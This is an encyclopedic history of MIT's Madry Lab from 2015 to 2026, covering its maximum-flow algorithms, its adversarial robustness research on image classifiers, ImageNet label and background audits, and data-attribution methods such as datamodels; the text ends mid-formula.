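# The Madry Lab at MIT: founding, growth and phases of research, 2015 to 2026

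## From graph algorithms to deep learning, 2015 to 2017

The Madry Lab is a research group in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Aleksander Madry, a Polish computer scientist who signs papers as Mądry, has led it since joining the MIT faculty in 2015. The group began with fast algorithms for graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. It became widely known for training image-recognition models that an attacker cannot easily fool, and later for methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Since 2023 Madry has spent much of his time at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. CSAIL's classification of the group's work still reflects its origins in algorithms. In October 2024, the CSAIL web page of Logan Engstrom, a doctoral student in the group, listed the project "Reliable and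 Robust Machine Learning" under the Algorithms Group.

Madry enrolled in computer science at the University of Wrocław to program video games, but changed his plans after following friends into classes on the theory of algorithms, according to a 2020 MIT News profile, *Doing machine learning the right way*. He received his doctorate from MIT in 2011 under Michel Goemans and Jonathan Kelner, both specialists in optimization. He then spent a year as a postdoc at Microsoft Research New England and joined the faculty of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) in 2012. He started as an assistant professor at MIT in February 2015, according to a faculty notice from that time, MIT School of Engineering's *Aleksander Madry*. He was an associate professor by 2018, had tenure by 2020, and held the Cadence Design Systems chair of computing by 2023, according to a short biography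 on the US Congress website, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT*.

### Maximum flow and electrical flows

Madry became known for his work on the maximum flow problem. The input is a graph with n vertices (the points) and m edges (the links), where one vertex is the source and another is the sink. Each edge e can carry at most its capacity, u_e. A flow assigns an amount f_e to every edge, and it is feasible if no edge exceeds its capacity and if the amount entering each vertex, other than the source and the sink, equals the amount leaving it. The task is to send as much as possible from the source to the sink. Researchers first posed the problem in the 1950s to study the Soviet railway system, and its uses include airline scheduling and matching job applicants to positions (Quanta Magazine, *Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow*, 2022).

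The classic approach, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, builds the flow one path at a time. The algorithm finds a path with spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as the tightest edge can carry, updates the remaining capacities and repeats. It also lets later steps send flow back to undo a poor early choice. In the 1970s Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan, and independently Alexander Karzanov, reduced the running time for graphs with unit capacities to the order of m · min(√m, n^(2/3)). In a sparse graph, where m is roughly proportional to n, this is on the order of n^(3/2). Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao nearly matched the bound for general capacities in 1998. A textbook chapter, *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Optimization*, dates the next real progress to 2011.

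That progress came in a paper by five people, including Madry, then a doctoral student, and his adviser Kelner. In *Electrical Flows, Laplacian Systems, and Faster Approximation of Maximum Flow*, Christiano, Kelner and colleagues (2010) treated each edge as a resistor with resistance r_e and computed the current that runs when a given amount enters at the source and leaves at the sink. This electrical flow minimizes the energy, which is the sum of r_e · f_e² over all edges. Each vertex v has a potential φ_v, and by Ohm's law the current on an edge equals the difference in potential between its ends divided by its resistance. Solving a single linear system, Lφ = χ, gives the potentials, where χ lists where current enters and leaves, and L is the Laplacian, a matrix whose entries come from the conductances 1/r_e. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had earlier shown how to solve such systems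 in time nearly proportional to m, far faster than any known method for linear systems in general.

An electrical flow conserves current at every vertex but can exceed edge capacities. Raising the resistance of overloaded edges and solving again corrects this. Suppose one unit must cross from source to sink over two parallel edges, each of capacity 1/2, with resistances 1 and 2. Current divides in inverse proportion to resistance, so the first edge carries 2/3, which is 4/3 of its capacity, and the second carries 1/3. If the first edge's resistance is raised from 1 to 2, the current splits evenly and each edge carries exactly its capacity.

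In the full algorithm, every edge has a weight, initially 1, and its resistance grows with that weight. After each round the algorithm multiplies the weight by 1 + (ε/ρ) · |f_e|/u_e, where ε is the error the user will tolerate and ρ is the worst possible overload in any one round. With equal capacities, all resistances start out equal, so the two edges above would in fact share the current evenly from the first round. The algorithm returns the average of the flows from all rounds, not the last flow. This is why ρ matters, because if an edge carries ρ times its capacity in one round, it takes about ρ rounds to bring the average back down.

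Christiano and colleagues gave an example to show how large ρ can get. In it, k separate paths, each k edges long, run from source to sink, and one more edge joins the source and sink directly. All capacities are 1, so the maximum flow is k + 1. The k paths together have the same resistance as the single edge, so half of the current goes over that edge and overloads it by a factor of about √m/2. Deleting the edge removes the overload and lowers the maximum flow only from k + 1 to k. Christiano and colleagues showed that this approach works in general, and that deleting the few badly overloaded edges cuts the number of linear systems to solve from about √m to about m^(1/3). With some further sampling, the running time for a fixed error came to about m · n^(1/3). This and the other running times below leave out logarithmic factors.

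This result covered only approximate flows in undirected graphs. Madry's *Navigating Central Path with Electrical Flows* (2013), which he wrote at EPFL and partly at Microsoft before the MIT lab existed, dealt with exact flows in directed graphs with unit capacities. It uses interior-point methods, which start from a poor solution inside the permitted region and follow a curve called the central path towards the best one. Samuel Daitch and Spielman had shown in 2008 that, for flow problems, each step amounts to computing one electrical flow. But the best general guarantee was about √m steps, each taking time m, which gives the old running time of m^(3/2). Madry proved that the steps can be longer when the electrical flow resembles the current solution, then altered some edges and added auxiliary ones to improve the resemblance. This reduced the number of steps to m^(3/7) and the running time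 to m^(10/7), or about m^1.43.

"That was a shocker," Rao told Quanta Magazine. The excitement was about the barrier, not practical speed. For a graph with a million edges, m^(3/2) is less than three times m^(10/7), and the hidden logarithmic factors could easily cancel that gain.

At MIT, Madry found a simpler way to reach the same exponent. *Computing Maximum Flow with Augmenting Electrical Flows* (2016) drops the interior-point framework and builds up the flow in stages, as Ford and Fulkerson did, but each stage adds an electrical flow instead of a path. The graph of remaining capacities has directions, while current can run either way along a wire. Madry therefore worked in a symmetrized version of that graph, and kept the flow coupled to a set of vertex potentials so that the symmetrized graph could still carry a good share of the remaining flow. The running time is m^(10/7) · U^(1/7),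 where U is the largest capacity. This equals the 2013 result for unit capacities and is much better than the earlier (mU)^(10/7) for larger ones.

*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022), by Chen, Kyng and colleagues, has since overtaken both results. It solved the problem exactly in time m^(1+o(1)), where the exponent tends to 1 as the graph grows. It also solved the harder version in which each edge has a cost per unit of flow and the total cost must be minimized. Madry's approach took few steps but solved a new linear system over the whole network at each one. Chen and colleagues took far more steps, about m^(1+o(1)), but each step only pushes flow around a single cycle, which a data structure finds very quickly on average. Part of that data structure adapts a way of approximating graphs by trees that Madry had published in 2010. Madry told Quanta Magazine that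 the result was "essentially the best possible", and a year later *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2023) achieved it without using randomness. This work too was mainly a theoretical advance, since the gains appear only on networks far larger than those that arise in practice.

### The group's other optimization papers

Most of the young group's output stayed close to these methods. *Negative-Weight Shortest Paths and Unit Capacity Minimum Cost Flow* (2016), by Michael Cohen, Madry, Piotr Sankowski and Adrian Vladu, extended the m^(10/7) bound to two problems in which edges have costs. Madry's publication list also includes papers from these years on routing tables that keep working when links fail, matching algorithms for parallel computers, and the k-server problem, in which an algorithm must choose which of k servers to send to each request without knowing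 the next one.

*Matrix Scaling and Balancing via Box Constrained Newton's Method* (2017), by Cohen, Madry, Vladu and the doctoral student Dimitris Tsipras, is the paper that matters most for the rest of this history. Matrix scaling takes a table of nonnegative numbers and finds a multiplier for each row and each column so that the rows and columns of the new table add up to prescribed totals, often 1. Statisticians use it to standardize cross-tabulations, and engineers use it to make linear systems numerically stable. Cohen and his coauthors recast the task as minimizing a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, so any local minimum is the lowest point. Their method replaces the function near the current point with a quadratic approximation, which is reliable as long as no coordinate moves by more than a fixed amount. It roughly minimizes the approximation within the box defined by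 that limit, moves to the resulting point and repeats. If m is now the number of nonzero entries, the running time is nearly proportional to m whenever the best multipliers are not too unequal, as happens when every entry is positive. Earlier methods of comparable accuracy needed time on the order of n⁴ or more for an n-by-n matrix. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and three coauthors reached very similar results independently.

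Tsipras and Vladu also coauthored the group's first major paper on adversarial training, which appeared the same year, after the group had begun to move from graph algorithms to deep learning.

### The turn to deep learning

A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "dog", to an input, such as an image. In deep learning the classifier is a neural network, a stack of simple computing layers whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The training set is a collection of N inputs x_i with their correct labels y_i. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how wrong the network's output is on one example, and training means searching for parameters that make the average loss L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) small. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the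 parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. This is repeated many thousands of times, in practice with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples at each step. Researchers then check the trained classifier on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

Madry says he made the move out of curiosity. He told MIT News that MIT was full of talk about deep learning when he arrived, and that he wanted to know whether the excitement had real science behind it. The models gave good results, he said, but "no one actually understood how and why." The group ran one experiment after another on deep-learning models to find out. He gave this account some years later, in a profile by the university's press office, and he doesn't mention any practical motives, such as funding or what students wanted to work on. But his account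 fits the courses he taught. In the fall of 2015 he taught MIT's graduate course *6.S978 Graphs, Linear Algebra, and Optimization* (2015), and by the spring of 2018 he was teaching one called Science of Deep Learning.

The profile makes Madry's break with graph algorithms look more complete than it was. He continued to publish flow algorithms with Vladu until 2021. In August 2018, months after the adversarial training paper had appeared at a machine-learning conference, he received the Presburger Award for theoretical computer science. MIT CSAIL's *Aleksander Madry wins the Presburger Award* (2018) singled out his work on maximum flow.

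The later work can be read as optimization theory applied to deep learning, and lecture notes from before the change give this reading some support. *Lecture 13* (Mądry and Karzand, 2015), the notes of a class that Madry gave on 3 November 2015, generalizes gradient descent to different ways of measuring distance and applies it to maximum flow. The natural measure for that problem is the ℓ∞-norm, the size of the largest single coordinate. Under this measure, the best step moves every coordinate by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient entry. The notes also describe the standard method for problems with constraints, which is to take a step and then project the result back into the permitted region. An attacker who may change each pixel of an image by at most a small amount also faces an ℓ∞ constraint, and projected gradient descent, the attack at the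 centre of the 2017 adversarial paper, follows the same pattern of stepping and then projecting.

The resemblance is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Projection was a textbook tool, and the notes present it as one. For maximum flow, Madry instead built the projection into the function to be minimized. He proved in class that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, but that guarantee holds for convex functions, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Neural networks also lack anything like the Laplacian structure that made each electrical flow quick to compute, so what made the flow algorithms provably fast did not carry over.

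Old job descriptions are even weaker evidence. Before Madry started at MIT, the MIT School of Engineering notice listed "uncertainty in the context of optimization" among his interests. An undated page from the transition, MIT CSAIL's *Machine Learning and Algorithmic Challenges with Aleksander Madry*, lists the same interest beside machine-learning security. The phrase fits the k-server problem just as well as it fits adversarial examples, and Madry had been publishing on the k-server problem since 2011.

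The link between the group's work on algorithms and its work on deep learning is clearer in its people than in its theorems. Tsipras, who took the notes for the first class of the 2015 course, Mądry and Tsipras (2015), *Lecture 1*, coauthored the matrix scaling paper and then the adversarial one. Three of Madry's four coauthors on the adversarial paper (Tsipras, Vladu and Ludwig Schmidt) also wrote algorithms papers with him. They brought from that field a habit of thinking about the worst case, because an algorithm's guarantee has to hold for the worst possible input. Describing his research in an interview, Martineau (2018), *3Q*, Madry said that machine learning had reached acceptable average-case performance and that the next hurdle was the worst case. He said this after the robustness papers had come out, so it may be partly hindsight. The habit was older than those papers, but for neural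 networks the group had to study the worst case largely by experiment.

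## Adversarial robustness, 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, multiplies them by the weights 1 and −2, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the answer is "cat". Suppose also that an attacker can change each number by at most 0.15, the perturbation budget ε. The attacker reduces the score most by subtracting 0.15 from the first number and adding 0.15 to the second. The new input, (0.35, 0.25), scores 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so the answer becomes "dog".

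The attacker can shift a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. Even a small colour image has thousands of coordinates, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large shift. Near any given image, a neural network is roughly linear, with its gradient serving as the weights. Ian Goodfellow and two coauthors had already published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses this gradient to move every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss.

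### The 2017 paper

Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a definition of what a robust model should achieve:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, and E is the average over examples. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss small. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no permitted perturbation of that example can fool the model.

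The group attacked images with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves each pixel up or down by a small step α, according to the sign of its gradient entry, caps the pixel's total change at ε, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. The group used seven attack steps per update for photographs, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

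PGD could get stuck at a weak attack because the loss has many local maxima. To test this, the group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around several test images. The maxima it found were far apart but had almost the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They were extrapolating from experiments, and acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist.

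Robustness depended heavily on model size. Separating the boxes of permitted perturbations around data points can require a more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves. When the group trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they learned well from unaltered images. Networks trained against the weaker FGSM at large budgets learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

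The main tests used the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the robust network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. An ordinary network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the robust network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The paper described the CIFAR-10 result as "still far from satisfactory". The group published its code and invited other researchers to break both models.

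### How the defence fared

The lab's adversarial training had its first major outside test within a year. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven of them made gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or a step with no derivative. This stops PGD from finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove them. Athalye and his colleagues replaced the steps that blocked gradients with smooth approximations when computing gradients, and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. The lab's CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy, and they found no sign that it depended on obfuscated gradients. They also noted that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet, a much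 larger collection of photographs, and gave limited protection against other kinds of perturbation.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the lab's MNIST model resisted one kind of attack much better than others. They confirmed that it kept 88% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. But its accuracy fell to 35% when they instead limited the overall Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change to 1.5, and to 0% when the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount. An undefended network kept 19% accuracy in the 12-pixel test. A network that turned each pixel black or white before classifying the image, with no adversarial training, kept 64% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

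In the 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues had claimed protection mainly against small changes to every pixel, so most of this criticism concerns how far the result extends. But the later tests also challenged a result they had reported using PGD, that the MNIST model resisted ℓ2 attacks well. A comparable gradient attack left the model with 88% accuracy, while an attack that used only the model's decisions reduced it to 37%, so PGD had overstated the model's ℓ2 robustness.

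In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is very confident. Their Auto-PGD halves the step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. It found stronger attacks than ordinary PGD on the lab's MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Across 43 models, it lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of only about one or two percentage points more than PGD, depending on the loss. Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks into a test called AutoAttack. It lowered the reported scores of nearly all of the more than 50 published models they tested, often by over ten points. They still described adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

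PGD and AutoAttack remain standard; *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results under both. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 at the original budget of 8, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists this model fifth and one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so the best score is somewhat above 70.69%, compared with 45.8% in 2017. This is a large improvement, but a sizeable share of a simple dataset is still open to attack.

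### Robustness against accuracy

The lab's robust CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design, which reached 95.2%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked whether this loss was avoidable. When they trained on few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially on MNIST, but it reduced that accuracy when they used the full datasets.

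They then constructed a problem in which the conflict can be proved. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature predicts y barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The same change barely affects the strong feature, whose value is always 1 or −1.

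They proved that a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) in this problem, where p is the probability that the strong feature is right. Suppose p is 95% and the classifier is 99% accurate, so δ is 1%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unaltered examples, and the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these without exceeding its 1% error. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, it looks just like an unaltered example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier will usually assign it to that class. At best, the classifier gets a fifth of the remaining 95% right, which is 19% of all examples. More training data does not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself.

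The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but it doesn't establish whether real images resemble this problem. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and still found a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust CIFAR-10 models scored 82–94% on those images at the standard perturbation limit. Their robust accuracy reached at most 64%, so they probably did not include the leaderboard's strongest models. Under an ℓ2 limit, some robust models matched the ordinary reference model. The evidence therefore supports a common and persistent loss of accuracy with current methods, but it doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable for every image task.

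### Features or bugs

The weak features in that problem are useful to a classifier but easy for an attacker to reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary image datasets are full of such features. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if this average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both reduce the loss.

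The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and use PGD to change the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a bird may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

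To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabelled. Yet with random target classes, the new classifier scored 63.3% on the real CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every class took the label of the next class on the list. This made visible features misleading, because a classifier that learned what birds look like would label them cats. The classifier trained on this version still scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the harder version. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

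A second experiment instead built a "robust dataset" that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training image, the group started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network represented it in almost the same way as the training image. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a partly robust classifier, but training on images made in the same way with an ordinary network did not. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with the perturbation budget measured as an ℓ2 length.

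| Training | Unaltered images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The theory also held that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another because both have learned similar non-robust features. The group trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

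The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published six comments with replies in August 2019. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported no failed replications. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI and Preetum Nakkiran of Harvard and OpenAI were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling experiment.

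Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether PGD had also added robust features to the relabelled images. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% on the real test set after training on the random-label images. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, which makes the possible leak a larger share. In the harder version, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The harder version's 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower. The MIT group replied that it had designed the harder version for this reason.

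Nakkiran (2019) raised a more fundamental objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran built an attack that fools one network while keeping ten others correct. It succeeded 98.6% of the time, but its examples fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the harder relabelling experiment, the new attack yielded 2.5% accuracy on the real test set, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network and contain nothing useful. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A change of 0.01 per pixel flipped almost every answer, although a simple classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9.

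In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, so the second partly copies it, a process known as distillation.

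In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted Nakkiran's examples and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the problem, so removing bugs will not be enough to solve it. They replied to Wallace that the copying of useful features was their own hypothesis. Nakkiran's images also carried labels assigned by a trained network, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them, which is a good argument against the idea that a network can learn useful features from any set of another network's mistakes. But Wallace had still shown that learning from wrong labels doesn't require adversarial perturbations. The remaining claim is well supported but narrower than the original paper's title.

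The formal definition of a non-robust feature held up less well in the exchange. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every dataset contains features that satisfy it. Goh showed that a robust, useful feature mixed with useless noise could also satisfy it, and the MIT group agreed that its experiments supported a stronger claim than its definitions could express. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) addressed the philosophical question of whether these features are real properties of the world. Rival explanations have continued to appear, including *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. Other papers use non-robust features to explain different phenomena. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training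 data privacy* (2026) links them to the privacy of training data.

### Other studies and the lab's growth

The group took the same experimental approach to other popular techniques that worked for unclear reasons. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training, and its inventors credited its success to keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras, Ilyas and Madry disturbed those distributions with shifting noise, and the networks still trained well. They argued that the method helps by making the loss surface smoother, which makes each gradient more reliable for choosing the next step. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a program estimates a gradient, which shows how to change its behaviour to earn more reward. Ilyas, Engstrom and several coauthors found that these estimates were often only weakly related to the true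 gradient. In 2020 they found that much of the advantage of PPO, a leading algorithm, over its predecessor came from minor details of the code.

The core of the group changed quickly in these years. Of Madry's four coauthors on the 2017 paper, only Tsipras worked on both the trade-off paper and the features paper. Shibani Santurkar and Logan Engstrom joined for the trade-off paper, and Andrew Ilyas and Brandon Tran for the features paper. In 2019 the group released `robustness`, a Python library for training and attacking models, which Croce and Hein cited the following year. The group also explained its research on a blog called Gradient Science, where the post *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* followed an introduction to adversarial examples and two posts on robust training. Madry and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University taught a tutorial on adversarial robustness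 at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. Madry also became director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, which works on making machine learning systems reliable enough for practical use.

The US National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation funded the work behind the 2017 paper, and the MIT professor Wojciech Matusik provided computing resources. By 2019 the funders also included Microsoft, Intel, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Analog Devices. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $1,430,000 over three years for Madry's research on adversarial robustness.

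## Model debugging and data attribution, 2020 to 2023

The lab's work on non-robust features suggested that some of a classifier's strange mistakes come from its training data. From 2020 the group spent less time studying whether an attacker could fool a model and more time studying which data caused its behavior. The group started with ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

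### ImageNet's labels and backgrounds

ImageNet's creators collected photographs by entering the name of each class into search engines. They then showed the results for each class, such as "whippet", to online workers, who picked out the images that contained it. The workers did not know what the other classes were, so they could not tell when another label would fit better. Even if they had known, few of them could have distinguished ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier.

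In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) relabelled 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class. The full list of 1,000 labels was too long for workers to choose from, so the group first narrowed it to about 14 candidates per image by combining the original label with the top five predictions of ten models. Workers judged each candidate separately, which usually left fewer than five. A new set of workers then saw the remaining labels together, chose one for each distinct object and identified the main object.

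More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from several ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that did not match the ImageNet label. Classifiers were about ten percentage points less accurate on images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when the group counted the label of any object in the image as correct.

Classifiers also tended to give the official label even where people disagreed with it. Images labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently. A classifier can do well on them by learning that uniforms are common in "pickelhaube" images, a pattern in ImageNet that may not hold elsewhere.

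Most of the candidate labels came from models, so the audit could miss objects that no model had guessed. A separate relabelling by researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind supports the general finding. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that recent classifiers had improved substantially less on the new labels than on the old ones. Tsipras and his colleagues were somewhat more positive about progress, because people agreed more often with the more accurate models. But they found that non-expert workers could hardly tell a good model's predictions from the official labels, so such workers may be unable to measure further progress.

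The group next studied how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds in photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Classifiers trained only on the backgrounds named the right class 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much ordinary classifiers use backgrounds, the group pasted each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of the background. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random-class backgrounds for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for models trained only on the nine classes.

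For 87.5% of objects in the study, the group could find at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Like research on adversarial attacks, this test looked for the worst case, but it changed whole backgrounds instead of adding tiny perturbations. It doesn't measure how often ordinary photographs mislead a model, and few of the original backgrounds caused mistakes. More often, a classifier needed the background to get the answer right, which happened in about 35% of the test images.

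Training models on images of objects with random backgrounds raised their accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs. More accurate ImageNet models were better at using backgrounds but also more robust to changes in them, so their gains had not come only from better use of backgrounds.

### Tools for debugging

Each of these studies needed a dataset built to expose one kind of error. The lab also built more general tools. With Microsoft Research, it released *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), software that tests vision models on photorealistic simulated scenes, so that users can vary the conditions and see where a model fails.

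*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) presented a method for repairing a known fault in a classifier. Suppose a classifier recognizes cars partly by their wheels and fails on a car with wooden wheels. The usual remedy is to train the model further on photographs of such cars, but it may still fail on trucks and scooters with wooden wheels. The lab's method instead makes the network treat any wooden wheel as it would a standard one, which helps with every class of vehicle.

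The method treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. For each part of the image, the layer receives a list of numbers k, the key, and multiplies it by its weights W to produce a value, v = Wk, which later layers use. For example, if a standard wheel has the key (1, 0), a wooden wheel has the key (0, 1), and the weights are (1, 0), the layer outputs 1 for the standard wheel and 0 for the wooden one.

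To edit the rule, the user copies a photograph of a car and makes the wheels in the copy look wooden. The method takes the key from the copy and the desired value from the original, then changes the weights so that the key produces that value. In the example, the new weights are (1, 1), and both wheels produce 1. Real keys are much longer and overlap, so a careless change would affect unrelated objects. The method therefore makes only a rank-one change to the weights, which alters the layer's response along a single direction in the space of keys. This direction is chosen to disturb the keys of ordinary images as little as possible.

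This can work from a single pair of images, far less data than retraining usually requires, but the user must already know which rule is wrong.

### Datamodels

Datamodels do not require the user to suspect a particular rule. They estimate how each training example affects a model's output on one chosen input, the target. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) built them as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it.
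2. Train a new model from scratch on that subset, and record one number that describes its output on the target.
3. Repeat this many times with different subsets.
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the number from which training examples were in the subset.

For image classifiers, the recorded number was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the image. The datamodel predicts the margin by summing the weights of the examples in the subset and adding a constant.

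For a training set of three examples, the constant might be 0.2 and the weights 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. Training on examples 1 and 3 gives a predicted margin of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0, while training on example 3 alone gives 0.5. Example 2 has a negative weight, so including it slightly lowers the predicted margin for the correct answer. Weights are often negative when a training image looks like the target but belongs to another class.

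With m trained models, the fitting step chooses the weights θ that minimize

(1/m) Σ (predicted margin − actual margin)² + λ Σ |θ_i|

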